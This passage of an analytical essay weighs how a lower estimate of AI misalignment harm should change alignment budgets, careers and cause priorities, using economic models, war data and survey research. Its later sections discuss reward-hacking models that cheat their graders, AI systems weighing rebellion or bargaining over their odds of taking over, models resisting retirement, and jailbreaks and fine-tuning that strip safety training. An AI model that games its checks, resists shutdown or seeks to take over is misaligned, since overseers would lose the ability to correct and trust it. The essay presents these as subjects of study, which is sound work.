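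Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but the researchers found no such tendency in wars between states. That comparison is uncertain because they had detailed data on only 18 wars between states that lasted more than a year. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller similarly said in an article from Ohio State University's Mershon Center that the deadliest wars were much more ordinary than people assume, and resulted from a series of decisions by people who didn't want to stop fighting.

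Escalation makes Barnett's comparison stronger in one respect. Suppose a war kills 5,000 people in its first year and annual deaths double in each of the next three years. The total is 75,000. If the war had started with 2,500 deaths and escalated at the same rate, the total would have been 37,500. Learning that wars start half as violently as expected would therefore halve the expected deaths from large wars too, unless it also changed the estimate of how wars escalate. By contrast, learning that small wars are easier to recover from might not change expectations about large ones.

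The same applies to AI if a catastrophe would grow out of everyday faults, as in Christiano's story of proxies that slowly go wrong. Evidence that those faults are milder than expected could then also lower the estimated risk of catastrophe.

### Peace, near-extinction and extinction

Deaths may also be the wrong measure of how bad the worst outcomes are. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

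If only deaths count, most people are clearly right. With 8 billion people alive, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, and killing everyone would add only 80 million. Parfit disagreed because survivors could rebuild, whereas extinction would also prevent everything that later generations might have done and enjoyed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has offered 10¹⁶ as a conservative estimate of the number of possible future lives. If those lives count as much as present ones and survivors are sure to recover, the difference between the two wars is more than a million times as great as the difference between peace and the 99% war.

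That conclusion depends on the survivors' chance of recovery, r. Let F be the value of the future, and assume it is so large that present deaths hardly affect the comparison. Compared with peace, the expected loss from the 99% war is about (1 − r)F, and killing everyone adds rF. The difference between the two wars is therefore greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war only if r is above about one half. If the survivors would probably never rebuild, most of the expected loss comes from the deaths of the first 99%.

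Some moral views don't treat extinction as uniquely bad. If it is bad mainly because it kills the people now alive, a war that kills nearly everyone is nearly as bad. On other views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering it causes. People who see no value in creating new happy lives also have less reason to regret the loss of future generations.

Barnett's argument fails under each of these views. The 96% share counted only deaths, so it holds even if we give future people no weight. On Parfit's view, the share would be even closer to 100%.

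### How people judge extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about public opinion. They asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more plausible. Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants which difference was greater, and classed them as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying.

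Some participants got only the question. Others first read either a reminder to consider the long-term consequences or a description of the long and extremely happy future humanity would have if it survived.

| Participants | Plain question | Reminder of the long term | Very good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| US public | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | Not tested | 77% |
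| People devoted to reducing existential risk | 86% | Not tested | 95% |

Parfit was therefore right about most people's first reaction. Schubert and colleagues suspected that sympathy for the victims led people to focus on immediate deaths. The share of the British public who found extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 44% when the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people, and to 47% when it made people infertile instead of killing them. In the US, the increase was smaller for zebras and not statistically significant for infertility.

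These results suggest that many people leave the long term out of their first answer. They don't show that Parfit was right, because telling people the future would be happy changed the facts of the case as well as reminding them of something they had overlooked. The researchers also recruited the participants devoted to reducing existential risk from groups and a newsletter that attract people with such views, and only 65 of them answered the main question.

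*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) examined how such judgements affect priorities. About two thirds of Americans in its surveys thought extinction within the next century would be bad, yet on average they ranked preventing it sixth among eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In one survey, the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would need to be 30% for prevention to be society's top priority.

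In an experiment, the researchers first asked some participants how likely the deaths of everyone in a city of a million would have to be to deserve top priority. These participants then set a lower threshold for extinction, with a median of 9.5% instead of 20%. But the question hardly changed their priorities when they had to choose between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare. Teaching people to calculate expected value didn't either. Most people therefore don't seem to set priorities by multiplying probability by harm, so a lower estimate of the harm from misalignment might have little effect on public opinion, whether or not it should.

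### Where AI differs from war

War and misalignment both probably do limited harm in most cases and could do extreme harm in a few, which is the similarity that matters most to Barnett's argument.

Nobody has a record of AI failures comparable to the record of wars. The uncertainty in a fitted power-law exponent α is roughly (α − 1)/√n, where n is the number of cases. This gives 0.07 for Clauset's 51 wars, but would give 0.24 for five cases with the same exponent. Even if researchers knew that AI failures followed a power law and knew the worst possible size, five such cases would leave the share of harm from the largest failures anywhere between about 81% and 99%. AI systems also change much faster than researchers could add cases to such a record.

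AI failures are also less independent of one another than wars are. The gaps between the starts of wars are consistent with a constant chance of a new war each year, although alliances can draw more countries into a war once it begins. Copies of an AI model can share a flaw and fail together, so the record of ordinary cases is an even weaker guide to the worst case for AI than for war.

Countries at war can make peace. About 79% of the wars in Clauset's data ended within two years, and the longest lasted 11. Ending an ordinary software fault takes no negotiation, because developers can withdraw the software, as OpenAI did with its flattering update to GPT-4o. A powerful AI that resisted correction would be more like an enemy country, though it might be harder to trust in a peace deal, for the reasons Goldstein gives.

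The harm from losing control to AI might also never stop. Suppose a war destroys 5% of the world's output each year for four years, for a total loss of a fifth of one year's output. If people permanently lost control of the economy and were 5% worse off as a result, their total loss would equal the war's after four years and be 25 times as large after a century. They might all survive, in which case a count of deaths, the measure used in the data on war, would be zero. But they might still be unable to rebuild what they had lost, so Parfit's argument about extinction could apply to them as well.

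## How much alignment work would a lower expected cost justify?

How much to spend on preventing an expected loss depends on both its size and what the money can achieve. A simple model that combines the two shows how Barnett and Shah can both be right.

Let L be the expected loss from misalignment if nobody spends anything on alignment, and let s be the amount people spend. Suppose that spending reduces the expected loss to L × e^(−ks), where k measures how well the spending works. If k is 0.1 per billion dollars, each extra billion removes a little under 10% of whatever loss remains. People bear the cost of the work as well as the remaining loss, so the total cost is

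s + L × e^(−ks).

Spending should rise until one more dollar saves only one dollar. This happens when kL × e^(−ks) = 1, so the best amount to spend is

s = ln(kL) / k.

If kL is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves no more than a dollar, and the best amount is zero.

Halving the loss L lowers the best budget by ln(2)/k, which is $6.9 billion here. The reduction is the same whatever the size of L, provided the best budget was originally at least $6.9 billion.

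| Expected loss without alignment work | Best spending | Best spending if the loss is half as large | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 billion | $46 billion | $39 billion | 15% |
| $100 billion | $23 billion | $16 billion | 30% |
| $20 billion | $7 billion | Nothing | 100% |

Shah's "no effect" is nearly right in the first row, where most of the work is still worth doing. Barnett expects that he would become much less convinced of the need to act, which fits the last row. Ignoring the lower estimate would waste $1.9 billion in every row, but that is 4% of the lowest possible total cost in the first row and 19% in the last.

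These figures halve the whole expected loss, as Shah did. If only the lesser harms were half as bad, as Barnett worded it, L would fall by about 0.4%, using the earlier figures for extinction and moderate harm. The best budget in the first row would then fall by about $45 million out of $46 billion.

### Does the money buy any safety?

The table assumes that alignment work is quite effective. Here is the same calculation for a loss of $1,000 billion with less effective work.

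| Effectiveness (k, per billion dollars) | Loss the first billion prevents | Best spending | Best spending if the loss is half as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $95 billion | $46 billion | $39 billion |
| 0.01 | $10 billion | $230 billion | $161 billion |
| 0.002 | $2 billion | $347 billion | Nothing |
| 0.001 | $1 billion | Nothing | Nothing |

When alignment work is very effective, a small budget solves most of the problem. As the work becomes less effective, the best budget rises at first because doing it properly costs more, but eventually the work achieves too little to be worth buying. In the third row, halving a trillion-dollar loss reduces the best budget to zero. Shah's answer therefore requires both a huge expected loss and alignment work effective enough that the first dollar saves far more than two dollars.

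In this model, the best budget is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss L. It reaches that share when kL equals e, about 2.72. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb found the same limit in 2002 when they studied how much firms should spend on protecting information, and showed that it holds for two broad families of assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies Gordon and Loeb's approach to controls on what AI agents may do.

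The best budget can be far below the 37% ceiling. With a loss of $1,000 billion and k at 0.1, it is under 5% of the loss. The ceiling doesn't hold when protection is all or nothing. If $90 billion would completely prevent a $100 billion loss and any smaller sum would achieve nothing, it is worth spending the $90 billion. But if the loss would be only $50 billion, it is better to spend nothing. Alignment may be partly all or nothing, since a method that almost works could give little protection against a very capable system.

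### An estimate for a whole society

Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the same kind of curve to estimate how much a country should spend. He starts from the $10 million that US government agencies use as the value of preventing one death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. He also notes that the United States effectively gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

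In Jones's main case, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a sum equal to one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He gives no weight to future generations in this calculation.

| Assumption changed from the main case | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
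|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Preventing a death is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Halving the risk has the same effect as halving the value of a life, because only their product matters. Either change cuts the best budget by nearly half. By Jones's formula, halving the risk a second time, to 0.25%, would cut the budget to about 0.6% of GDP, and a third halving would cut it to zero. A society in his main case should therefore respond to news of a lower risk much more as Barnett expected than as Shah did. The effect is smaller if people give some weight to the future. When one future generation counts, halving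 the risk lowers the budget from 29.5% of GDP to about 20%.

The table also shows that more effective work can justify a smaller budget, as in the simple model. But if the work were only one-fifth as effective as in the main case, the best budget would be zero.

Jones has to assume how effective the spending is, so he also tries 10 million combinations of assumptions. The risk ranges from 0% to 2%, and spending can remove anywhere between none and all of it. The best budget averages 8.1% of GDP, and it is at least 1% in about 65% of the combinations. In a third of them it is zero, mostly because the risk is low and the spending is ineffective. The average supports taking alignment spending seriously, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular research programme works.

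*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence will harm people, without considering what incentives it would have to help or harm them. Barnett's argument about trade concerns those incentives. If someone found it convincing enough to halve their estimate of the risk, the spending justified under Jones's model would fall from 15.8% of GDP to 8.3%.

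### The price of certainty

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) calculates what share of consumption a benevolent planner would give up every year, forever, to eliminate the risk from AI. AI has fully automated the planner's economy, and the figures here assume that it grows by 30% a year and that the planner discounts the future at 3% a year. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption. The other figures in this table follow from the same formula.

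| Chance of immediate extinction | Share of consumption the planner would give up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 65% |
| 1% | 19% |
| 0.5% | 10% |

If a 10% risk is halved, the share of consumption the planner would give up to avoid it falls by only about a quarter, because each further sacrifice hurts more when there is less left to consume. For a 1% risk, halving it lowers that share by almost half. Growiec and Prettner also consider a 1% chance of immediate extinction followed by a 1% chance 50 years later. The planner would give up at least 10% of consumption to avoid both, even if growth were slower and the discount rate higher.

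These figures are the most the planner would give up for a guaranteed cure, which no alignment programme can offer. For a programme with a 10% chance of removing a 10% risk, the planner would give up about a fifth of consumption, compared with 87.5% for a guaranteed cure. The estimates show how much is at stake, but a government would still need something like k to set a budget.

In the same study, under the assumptions Growiec and Prettner prefer, the planner would let such an AI take over the economy only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28%. Lowering the estimated risk from 10% to 5% would therefore not change the planner's decision, but lowering it from 0.4% to 0.2% would lead the planner to allow the takeover.

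### A budget can shrink a little, but a career usually can't

Few people can move 15% of a career to another field, so a researcher has to compare alignment with the best job she could do instead. If the expected loss halves and her work becomes half as valuable, she should leave only if the other job is worth more than half of what her alignment work was worth before.

Suppose a researcher's alignment work is worth 100 units and her best alternative is worth 30. If a lower estimate of the expected cost of misalignment reduces the value of her alignment work to 50, she should stay. If the alternative were worth 60, she should switch to it.

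Suppose that 150 of 1,000 alignment researchers have an alternative worth between 50% and 100% as much as their current work. The news gives those 150 a reason to leave, so the field should shrink by 15%, yet the other 850 can all truthfully give Shah's answer. Shah described his own choice, but Barnett's question was partly about the field.

The people whose work was only just worth doing should leave. In the first case of the simple model, the first billion dollars of a $46 billion budget prevents $95 billion of loss, and the last dollar prevents one dollar. After the halving, the first billion still prevents $48 billion, but the last dollar prevents just 50 cents. Ending the least useful projects raises the value of the last dollar, which returns to one dollar when spending falls to $39 billion.

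Established researchers also have more to lose by moving, because they would leave behind skills and contacts that took years to build. A student choosing a first job may have several options of almost equal value, so the same news should affect new entrants more than people in mid-career.

A discovery that doesn't change a decision by itself can still matter when combined with later ones. The researcher whose alternative is worth 30 should stay when the value of her work falls from 100 to 50, but she should leave if a second discovery lowers it to 25. She needs to keep track of the total reduction, because if she treats each discovery as too small to matter and then forgets it, she may stay long after the alternative has become the better choice.

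### Choosing among alignment projects

Shah also thought that a uniform halving would not change his choices within alignment. Suppose two projects cost the same, and one would prevent 12 units of expected harm from everyday faults while the other would prevent 10 units from a loss of control. If every kind of harm becomes half as likely, the projects prevent 6 and 5 units, so the first is still better. If only the everyday harm becomes half as likely, they prevent 6 and 10 units, so the second is better.

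A funder would also keep the same ranking after a uniform halving, but should stop funding further up the list. A project that used to prevent $1.50 of harm per dollar would prevent only 75 cents. One researcher with fixed working hours needs only the top of the list, which is another reason Shah could ignore news that a funder should act on.

The same thing happens in Gan's model of how an AI laboratory should divide its computing power. The laboratory starts with 50% on making models more capable, 5% on safety and 45% on serving customers. A regulator wants more safety work but limits how much service customers may lose. In the main case, the limit is 11.5% of the service they would otherwise have received during an 18-month period of very rapid progress. That allowance raises safety's share to 14.8% if the share is held constant over the period. Doing much of the safety work early works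 better, because early discoveries reduce the danger for longer.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Chance with early safety work paid for by customers |
|---|---|
| 75% | 51% |
| 25% | 14% |
| 10% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 2.6% |

Halving the danger from 10% to 5% halves the benefit of the plan, from 4.7 percentage points to 2.4, but it doesn't change where the extra computing power should come from. In every row, it is better to take it from customers if they could use more than 63.5% of the total once the period of rapid progress is over, because they would then lose a great deal from delay. If they could use less than that, it is better to take some of it from capability research.

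The effectiveness of safety research does change the answer. Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time, but it also prolongs exposure to dangerous models. If safety researchers are only a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, they achieve much less with the extra time, and the 63.5% threshold drops to 38.2%. Customers should then pay in many cases where capability research would otherwise have contributed.

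Gan takes the regulator's allowance as given, so the model can't be used to work out how large that allowance should be. A regulator who learned that the danger was half as great might reasonably ask customers to give up less.

### What people spend now

For 2025 and 2026, the figures on computing power are better than those on money. Gan reports that Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing power for safety in one week of 2026. Serving paying customers took at most 38% of the company's spending on computing power in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. If research had taken the remaining 73% in that half-year, safety would have received about 4% of the total. The 6% figure covers one week at one company, and "safety" may include work on misuse as well as alignment.

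Growiec and Prettner rely on older estimates of about $50 million spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and about 400 people working on alignment in 2022. They say the number of people has surely risen since. The spending estimate is far below the economists' budgets. One per cent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year. Even if spending had grown a hundredfold since 2020, it would be $5 billion, less than 2% of that amount.

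Jones's main case implies a US budget of about $4.6 trillion a year, and halving the risk lowers it to about $2.4 trillion. Actual spending is far below both, so someone who accepted his assumptions would still want to increase spending after the halving, but by less. The simple model also supports an increase. If the expected loss is $1,000 billion and people currently spend $1 billion, the next dollar prevents about $90 of loss. Halving the expected loss reduces that to about $45.

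Growiec and Prettner call the present underinvestment "colossal". They are probably right if alignment research works even moderately well, but the size of the gap doesn't prove that it does. Hundreds of billions of dollars would also be hard to spend well in the near future, because there are too few trained researchers and new ones need time to gain experience. A funder could learn more about k by increasing spending in stages and checking whether the extra work reduces failures.

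### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Many people distrust arguments that multiply a tiny probability by a vast stake. Using Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ possible future lives, an action with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction would save 10,000 lives on average. But nobody can tell that chance from one in a quadrillion, which would save only ten lives on average, or from a similar chance of making things worse. If people used such estimates to decide how to spend money, anyone who could imagine a large enough stake could justify almost any project.

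Jones's calculation largely avoids this problem. He counts only people who are already alive, and a 1% risk isn't tiny. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Those researchers could be badly wrong, but a critic would have to explain why the risk is much lower than they think. If the risk were only 0.1%, Jones's other main assumptions would imply spending nothing, so his method doesn't justify spending on every remote possibility.

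The objection is stronger against Growiec and Prettner, whose results depend heavily on the distant future. By their formula, avoiding a 0.1% chance of immediate extinction is worth about 2% of consumption if the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, and about 15% at 0.2% a year, the lowest rate they consider. People sometimes answer the objection by capping how good an outcome can be, but in this model a cap makes the planner willing to give up almost everything to avoid extinction, because wealth beyond a certain point adds so little to a life that losing it hardly matters.

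One person's effect on a risk may be tiny even when the risk isn't. Suppose a researcher could remove one millionth of a 1% risk of extinction. Her work would have a one in 100 million chance of preventing extinction, but with eight billion people alive, it would save 80 lives on average. Ten thousand researchers like her would together remove about 1% of the risk. It would be odd to support the whole programme but reject each person's share of it as too unlikely to make a difference.

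But this defence assumes that each researcher's work helps at least a little. Gan notes that genuine safety research can also make AI systems more capable, which might bring the danger sooner. If a researcher can't tell whether her project would lower the risk or raise it, multiplying her effect by eight billion lives won't help her decide whether to pursue it.

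## If misalignment mattered less, where should the effort go?

People who choose between causes often score each one on scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem, and tractability is how much of it extra work would solve. Neglectedness is high when few people work on the problem already, which matters because the first people to arrive usually take the most useful tasks. In suitable units, the three multiply to give the good that one more dollar does:

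The good done per extra dollar equals (good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources / extra dollar).

The scores in this table are invented.

| Cause | Scale | Tractability | Neglectedness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, original estimate | 10 | 4 | 5 | 200 |
| Alignment, half the scale | 5 | 4 | 5 | 100 |
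| Misuse of AI | 8 | 5 | 3 | 120 |
| Quality of the long-term future | 9 | 1 | 8 | 72 |
| Natural pandemics | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 |

If the scale of alignment is halved, misuse ranks above it, because misuse had scored 60% as much. The other two causes still rank below alignment because they had scored less than half as much. Halving the value of the top option changes the best choice only if another option was already more than half as good, and the same is true when a researcher chooses a job.

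When a funder divides its money well, the last dollar does equal good in each cause it funds, so a lower estimate for one cause is a reason to move some money to the others. Suppose the value of an extra dollar in a cause is inversely proportional to the money already there. The funder should then divide its money in proportion to each cause's scale times tractability. If alignment scores 60 on that product and misuse scores 40, a funder with $100 million should give them $60 million and $40 million. If alignment's score falls to 30, the best split is about $43 million for alignment and $57 million for misuse.

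Lowering the score for misalignment may also change the score for misuse. If misalignment does less harm because AI will be weaker than people expected, misuse will probably do less harm too, and the ranking may not change. But if misalignment does less harm because AI systems mostly do what people ask, misuse could become a bigger problem.

### Systems that do as people ask

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that aligned AI raises the risk of catastrophic misuse. They mean systems that are much better than people at virtually all intellectual work. Someone who wants to seize power with such a system needs it to carry out a long plan reliably, which a badly misaligned system wouldn't do.

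Developers could in principle avoid this by aligning a system with the interests of everyone who matters morally, but other people can use the same techniques to align it with something else. Anyone with access to a model can try to jailbreak it. Anyone who can fine-tune it can remove its safety training with a tiny amount of further training. The developers, or anyone who steals the model, can also edit its internal activity directly.

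Many alignment techniques also help people with bad intentions. Training on human feedback makes a model more helpful and honest, which also helps someone who wants to make a pathogen. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. Another common aim of alignment research is corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct its goals. This would also let a new owner redirect the system.

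Suppose there is a 10% chance that misaligned AI takes over and, if it doesn't, a 10% chance of a misuse catastrophe. The total risk is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 19%.

If better alignment halves the chance of a takeover, the total falls to 14.5%. But if the same techniques raise the chance of a misuse catastrophe to 15%, the total is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.15 = 19.25%,

which is slightly worse than before. A mildly misaligned system may have this problem in full, since it could be obedient enough for a dictator's purposes.

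Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative. They looked at only a few techniques, and they don't think a higher risk of misuse would by itself be a reason to give up on alignment. They expect less of a trade-off from research on robustness, which makes a system's behaviour stable without giving anyone finer control over it. Independent risk assessments, clearer liability and less racing between companies would probably reduce the risks of both misalignment and misuse.

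Some people reply that it is pointless to ask whether misuse or misalignment is worse. They argue that if either could cause extinction, people have to deal with both, because nobody could try again after extinction with a different division of effort. They add that misuse could cause extinction only with very powerful AI, and AI that powerful would also be dangerous if it pursued its own goals.

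This is a good reason not to ignore either problem, but a funder still has to decide where to spend the next dollar. Humanity has to avoid both catastrophes, so preventing one is worth more when the other is less likely. If the chance of an AI takeover is 90%, eliminating a 10% risk of misuse raises the chance of survival from 9% to 10%. If the chance of a takeover is 10%, eliminating the same risk raises the chance of survival from 81% to 90%. Someone who moved from MIRI's level of pessimism to Shah's illustrative 10% should therefore value work on misuse nine times as highly. Moving from 10% to 5% would increase the value of that work by only about 6%.

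In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) thinks the usual distinction between misuse and loss of control hides the main danger, which is the power that superintelligence would confer, whether people or machines wielded it. Superintelligence might discover a "recipe for ruin", an inexpensive technology that could kill most of humanity, such as an engineered virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. Training models to refuse dangerous requests would be weak protection because other groups could build models that don't refuse, or modify existing ones. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning could make a freely available model much more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus.

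Nielsen would rather people strengthened governance and defences outside the AI companies, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. He admits he doesn't see a complete route to safety this way. If he is right, a lower estimate of the harm from misalignment should move effort towards those defences, since they would help no matter who misused the technology.

### Is a safe future a good one?

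Preventing a catastrophe would not guarantee a good future, though people sometimes write as if AI will either destroy humanity or, if developers align it, produce something close to utopia. Critics point out that aligned AI will probably do the tasks its users set. Companies can easily collect ratings of poems and computer code and train systems on them, but they can't do the same for just societies, and customers have little reason to pay them to try. Most people spend nearly all their money on themselves, their families and their friends, so obedient systems would mostly serve the same people.

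Such systems could let people spread wild animal suffering to other planets, create digital minds that suffer, or fight one another more effectively. The systems might also preserve moral mistakes that people haven't yet noticed.

How much this matters depends on how good the future would be by default. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100 units, and there is a 10% chance of extinction. If a future with people in it would be worth only 20 units, the expected value is 0.9 × 20 = 18. Eliminating the risk of extinction adds 2 units, while raising the quality of the future from 20 to 25 adds 4.5. If the future would be worth 80 units anyway, eliminating the risk adds 8 units, and a five-unit improvement in quality adds 4.5. If the chance of extinction were 5% instead, improving quality would add more in both cases, because there would be less to gain from preventing extinction.

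Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2022 that a superintelligence directed at people's ideal values would secure at least 95% of the future's potential. This doesn't contradict the critics, who doubt that anyone would build such a system by default. But their cause is probably the least tractable of the main rivals. People disagree about what a good future is, and researchers can't test a proposed improvement in values the way they can test whether a model refuses to help make a weapon. An AI that could persuade people of better values might also be able to deceive them.

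### Paying a system to behave

A lower estimate of harm could also justify more work on some kinds of alignment, because if people can live with mildly misaligned systems, learning how to do so is worthwhile.

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recommends that developers give a system the things it wants if they are easy to provide, even if developers never meant it to want them, and stop if they catch it undermining their control. For example, a model that has learned to want high scores from whatever program grades its work may cheat to get them, and punishing the cheating may only teach it to cheat more carefully. Developers could instead give it a nearly perfect score on every task unless they caught it misbehaving. They would give up little by doing this if the model only wanted the score itself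 and didn't care whether it changed the version that people use.

Suppose the payment is worth 99% of the best thing the model could get by rebelling, and the model assigns probability q to developers paying. Cooperation is then worth 0.99q. If a failed rebellion brings nothing, a rebellion with success probability p is worth p, so the model rebels only if p is greater than 0.99q. If q is 90%, it needs a better than 89% chance of success. If q is only 50%, a 50% chance is enough. The scheme therefore depends heavily on developers having a record of keeping their promises.

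Developers also have to find out what the model wants, which Redwood Research considers probably the biggest current obstacle. In two informal trials, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own, although in one it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity. It may have had no preferences, or thought developers would disapprove of them.

A more serious objection is that the model may also want something developers can't easily give it. If 90% of its motivation is a desire for scores and 10% is a desire for lasting power, satisfying the first may leave it acting almost entirely on the second, much as feeding people who hate their ruler gives them more time to plot. The scheme is therefore best suited to systems whose only serious fault is a desire that is easy to satisfy. Those systems are mildly misaligned, but developers would have to establish that they had no worse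 motive. Redwood Research doesn't expect the scheme to restrain a system vastly more powerful than humanity.

### Making it safe to confess

*Agenda*, an online proposal for trading with partly misaligned AI, begins with a problem that Barnett's argument about trade leaves open. A misaligned system has little reason to reveal itself today, because its developers would probably retrain it or shut it down. Under the proposal, a system that thinks it has a 20% chance of taking over the world could admit this and offer to give up the attempt in exchange for 20% of the resources at stake. If developers then showed it safeguards that reduced its chances to 5%, it should accept 5%.

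To make such talks possible, each side could appoint an AI delegate to negotiate in a sealed environment. The delegates would publish only their agreement, and the environment and their memories would then be destroyed so neither side could exploit the other's secrets. Independent organisations could hold resources in trust for an AI system that didn't yet know what it wanted.

This gives companies another reason to invest in alignment and security. In the example, safeguards that cut the system's chances from 20% to 5% also cut the offer needed for peace by three quarters.

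The main objection is that such deals could reward threats. A system that can earn 20% of everything by being able to take over has a reason to acquire or exaggerate that ability. *Agenda* treats the line between honest bargaining and blackmail as crucial but blurry, and doesn't say how to draw it. Goldstein's commitment problem also remains, because a system may suspect that the offer is a trap, and no company can promise it a share of the world's resources.

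Some people would go further and accept that AI systems will have lasting preferences of their own. The online essay *Imperfect alignment to servitude isn't inherently lethal* compares a safe system of this kind to a vegan, who wants many things unrelated to animals but won't hurt animals to get them. Its author has seen models respond with distress to the prospect of being retired, and thinks that training such preferences away teaches models to hide them. If developers respected the preferences, models might be more honest and learn to treat weaker beings well.

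The essay concedes that this could strengthen the preferences, in which case a model would need to care about people even more to remain safe. One critic added that failures are easier to notice when developers aim for something narrow. Developers who expect a model to have strange wants may get used to warning signs. This objection is strong because developers can't correct a fault they have learned to regard as part of a model's character.

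### When nearly right is worse than badly wrong

All these proposals assume that a nearly aligned system is safer than a badly misaligned one. Brian Tomasik argues on his website, Reducing Suffering, that the nearly aligned system could be much worse. A system whose only goal is to make paper clips has no particular reason to create beings that feel pain, but one that has learned most of what people care about might fill the universe with such beings and get something important about them wrong.

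In his simplest example, developers give a superintelligence a perfect description of human values, but an error reverses the sign. The system then tries to make everything as bad as possible, and the more accurate the description, the worse the result. In a slightly more realistic example, people ask for as many happy minds as possible, but the system misunderstands happiness and creates vast numbers of minds with severe depression or anxiety.

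Tomasik points out that small errors already have this effect in ordinary life. In 2016, a member of Hillary Clinton's campaign staff meant to call a fraudulent email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the campaign chairman's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

If near misses are the worst outcome, alignment research could at first make things worse. A near miss can't happen with no research, because the system's goals then have nothing to do with human values, or with perfect research, because the goals then match those values. The risk must peak at some level of research in between, though nobody knows which, and more research increases the risk until humanity passes that level.

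The argument is strongest for someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering. Suppose the future will by default contain one millionth of the suffering that could exist. A system that opposes suffering can prevent at most that millionth, but a system with that goal reversed would produce all the suffering that could exist. If the chance of a reversal were more than about one in a million, making the system care about suffering would do more harm than good on average. Someone who mainly wants to create happiness has less to fear from a reversal, because most of the happiness that could exist doesn't exist yet and can't be lost.

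This calculation relies on large assumptions. It assumes a system that is powerful enough to reshape the universe and that nobody can correct. It also assumes that the mistake leaves the system's interest in creating minds intact, which Christiano's doubts about recognisable near misses make less likely. Finally, it treats paper clips as harmless, but Tomasik himself says he doesn't know enough to have a firm view. A system that cared nothing for people might simulate them in terrible pain whenever that was useful, while a nearly aligned one might at least avoid torture.

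A reversed sign isn't really mild misalignment either, because it produces the largest possible error. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best state would score 0 and the worst would score 1. The mistake may be a single character in the code, but almost any test would expose it unless the reversal happened after testing. Error-correcting memory and independent teams could make such a late reversal very unlikely. Depressed minds are a better example of mild misalignment, because a system could agree with people about nearly everything and still be wrong about how a new kind of mind feels.

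Even someone who accepts the argument has little reason to stop alignment research. Tomasik thinks research specifically on avoiding near misses would probably do more good than changing the total amount of alignment work. Such research would also address the possibility that a small error could do more harm than a large one, which is most at odds with Barnett's premise.

### Believing that AI is safer

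A lower estimate of harm may also lead people to use AI more widely. Suppose that deploying s units of AI brings a benefit of 2s and does harm equal to c × s², where c is the harm from deploying one unit. The best amount to deploy is then 1/c. If people lower their estimate of c from 1 to 0.5, they will deploy twice as much.

| Situation | Amount deployed | Benefit | Harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
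| Unit cost is 1, and people know it | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit cost is 0.5, and people know it | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Unit cost is 1, but people think it is 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

If the lower estimate is correct, total harm still doubles because people use so much more AI. The extra use is worth it, since the benefit grows by more than the harm. But alignment researchers then have more harm to prevent, so a lower estimate for each system doesn't necessarily reduce the need for their work. If the lower estimate is wrong, harm quadruples and cancels the whole benefit.

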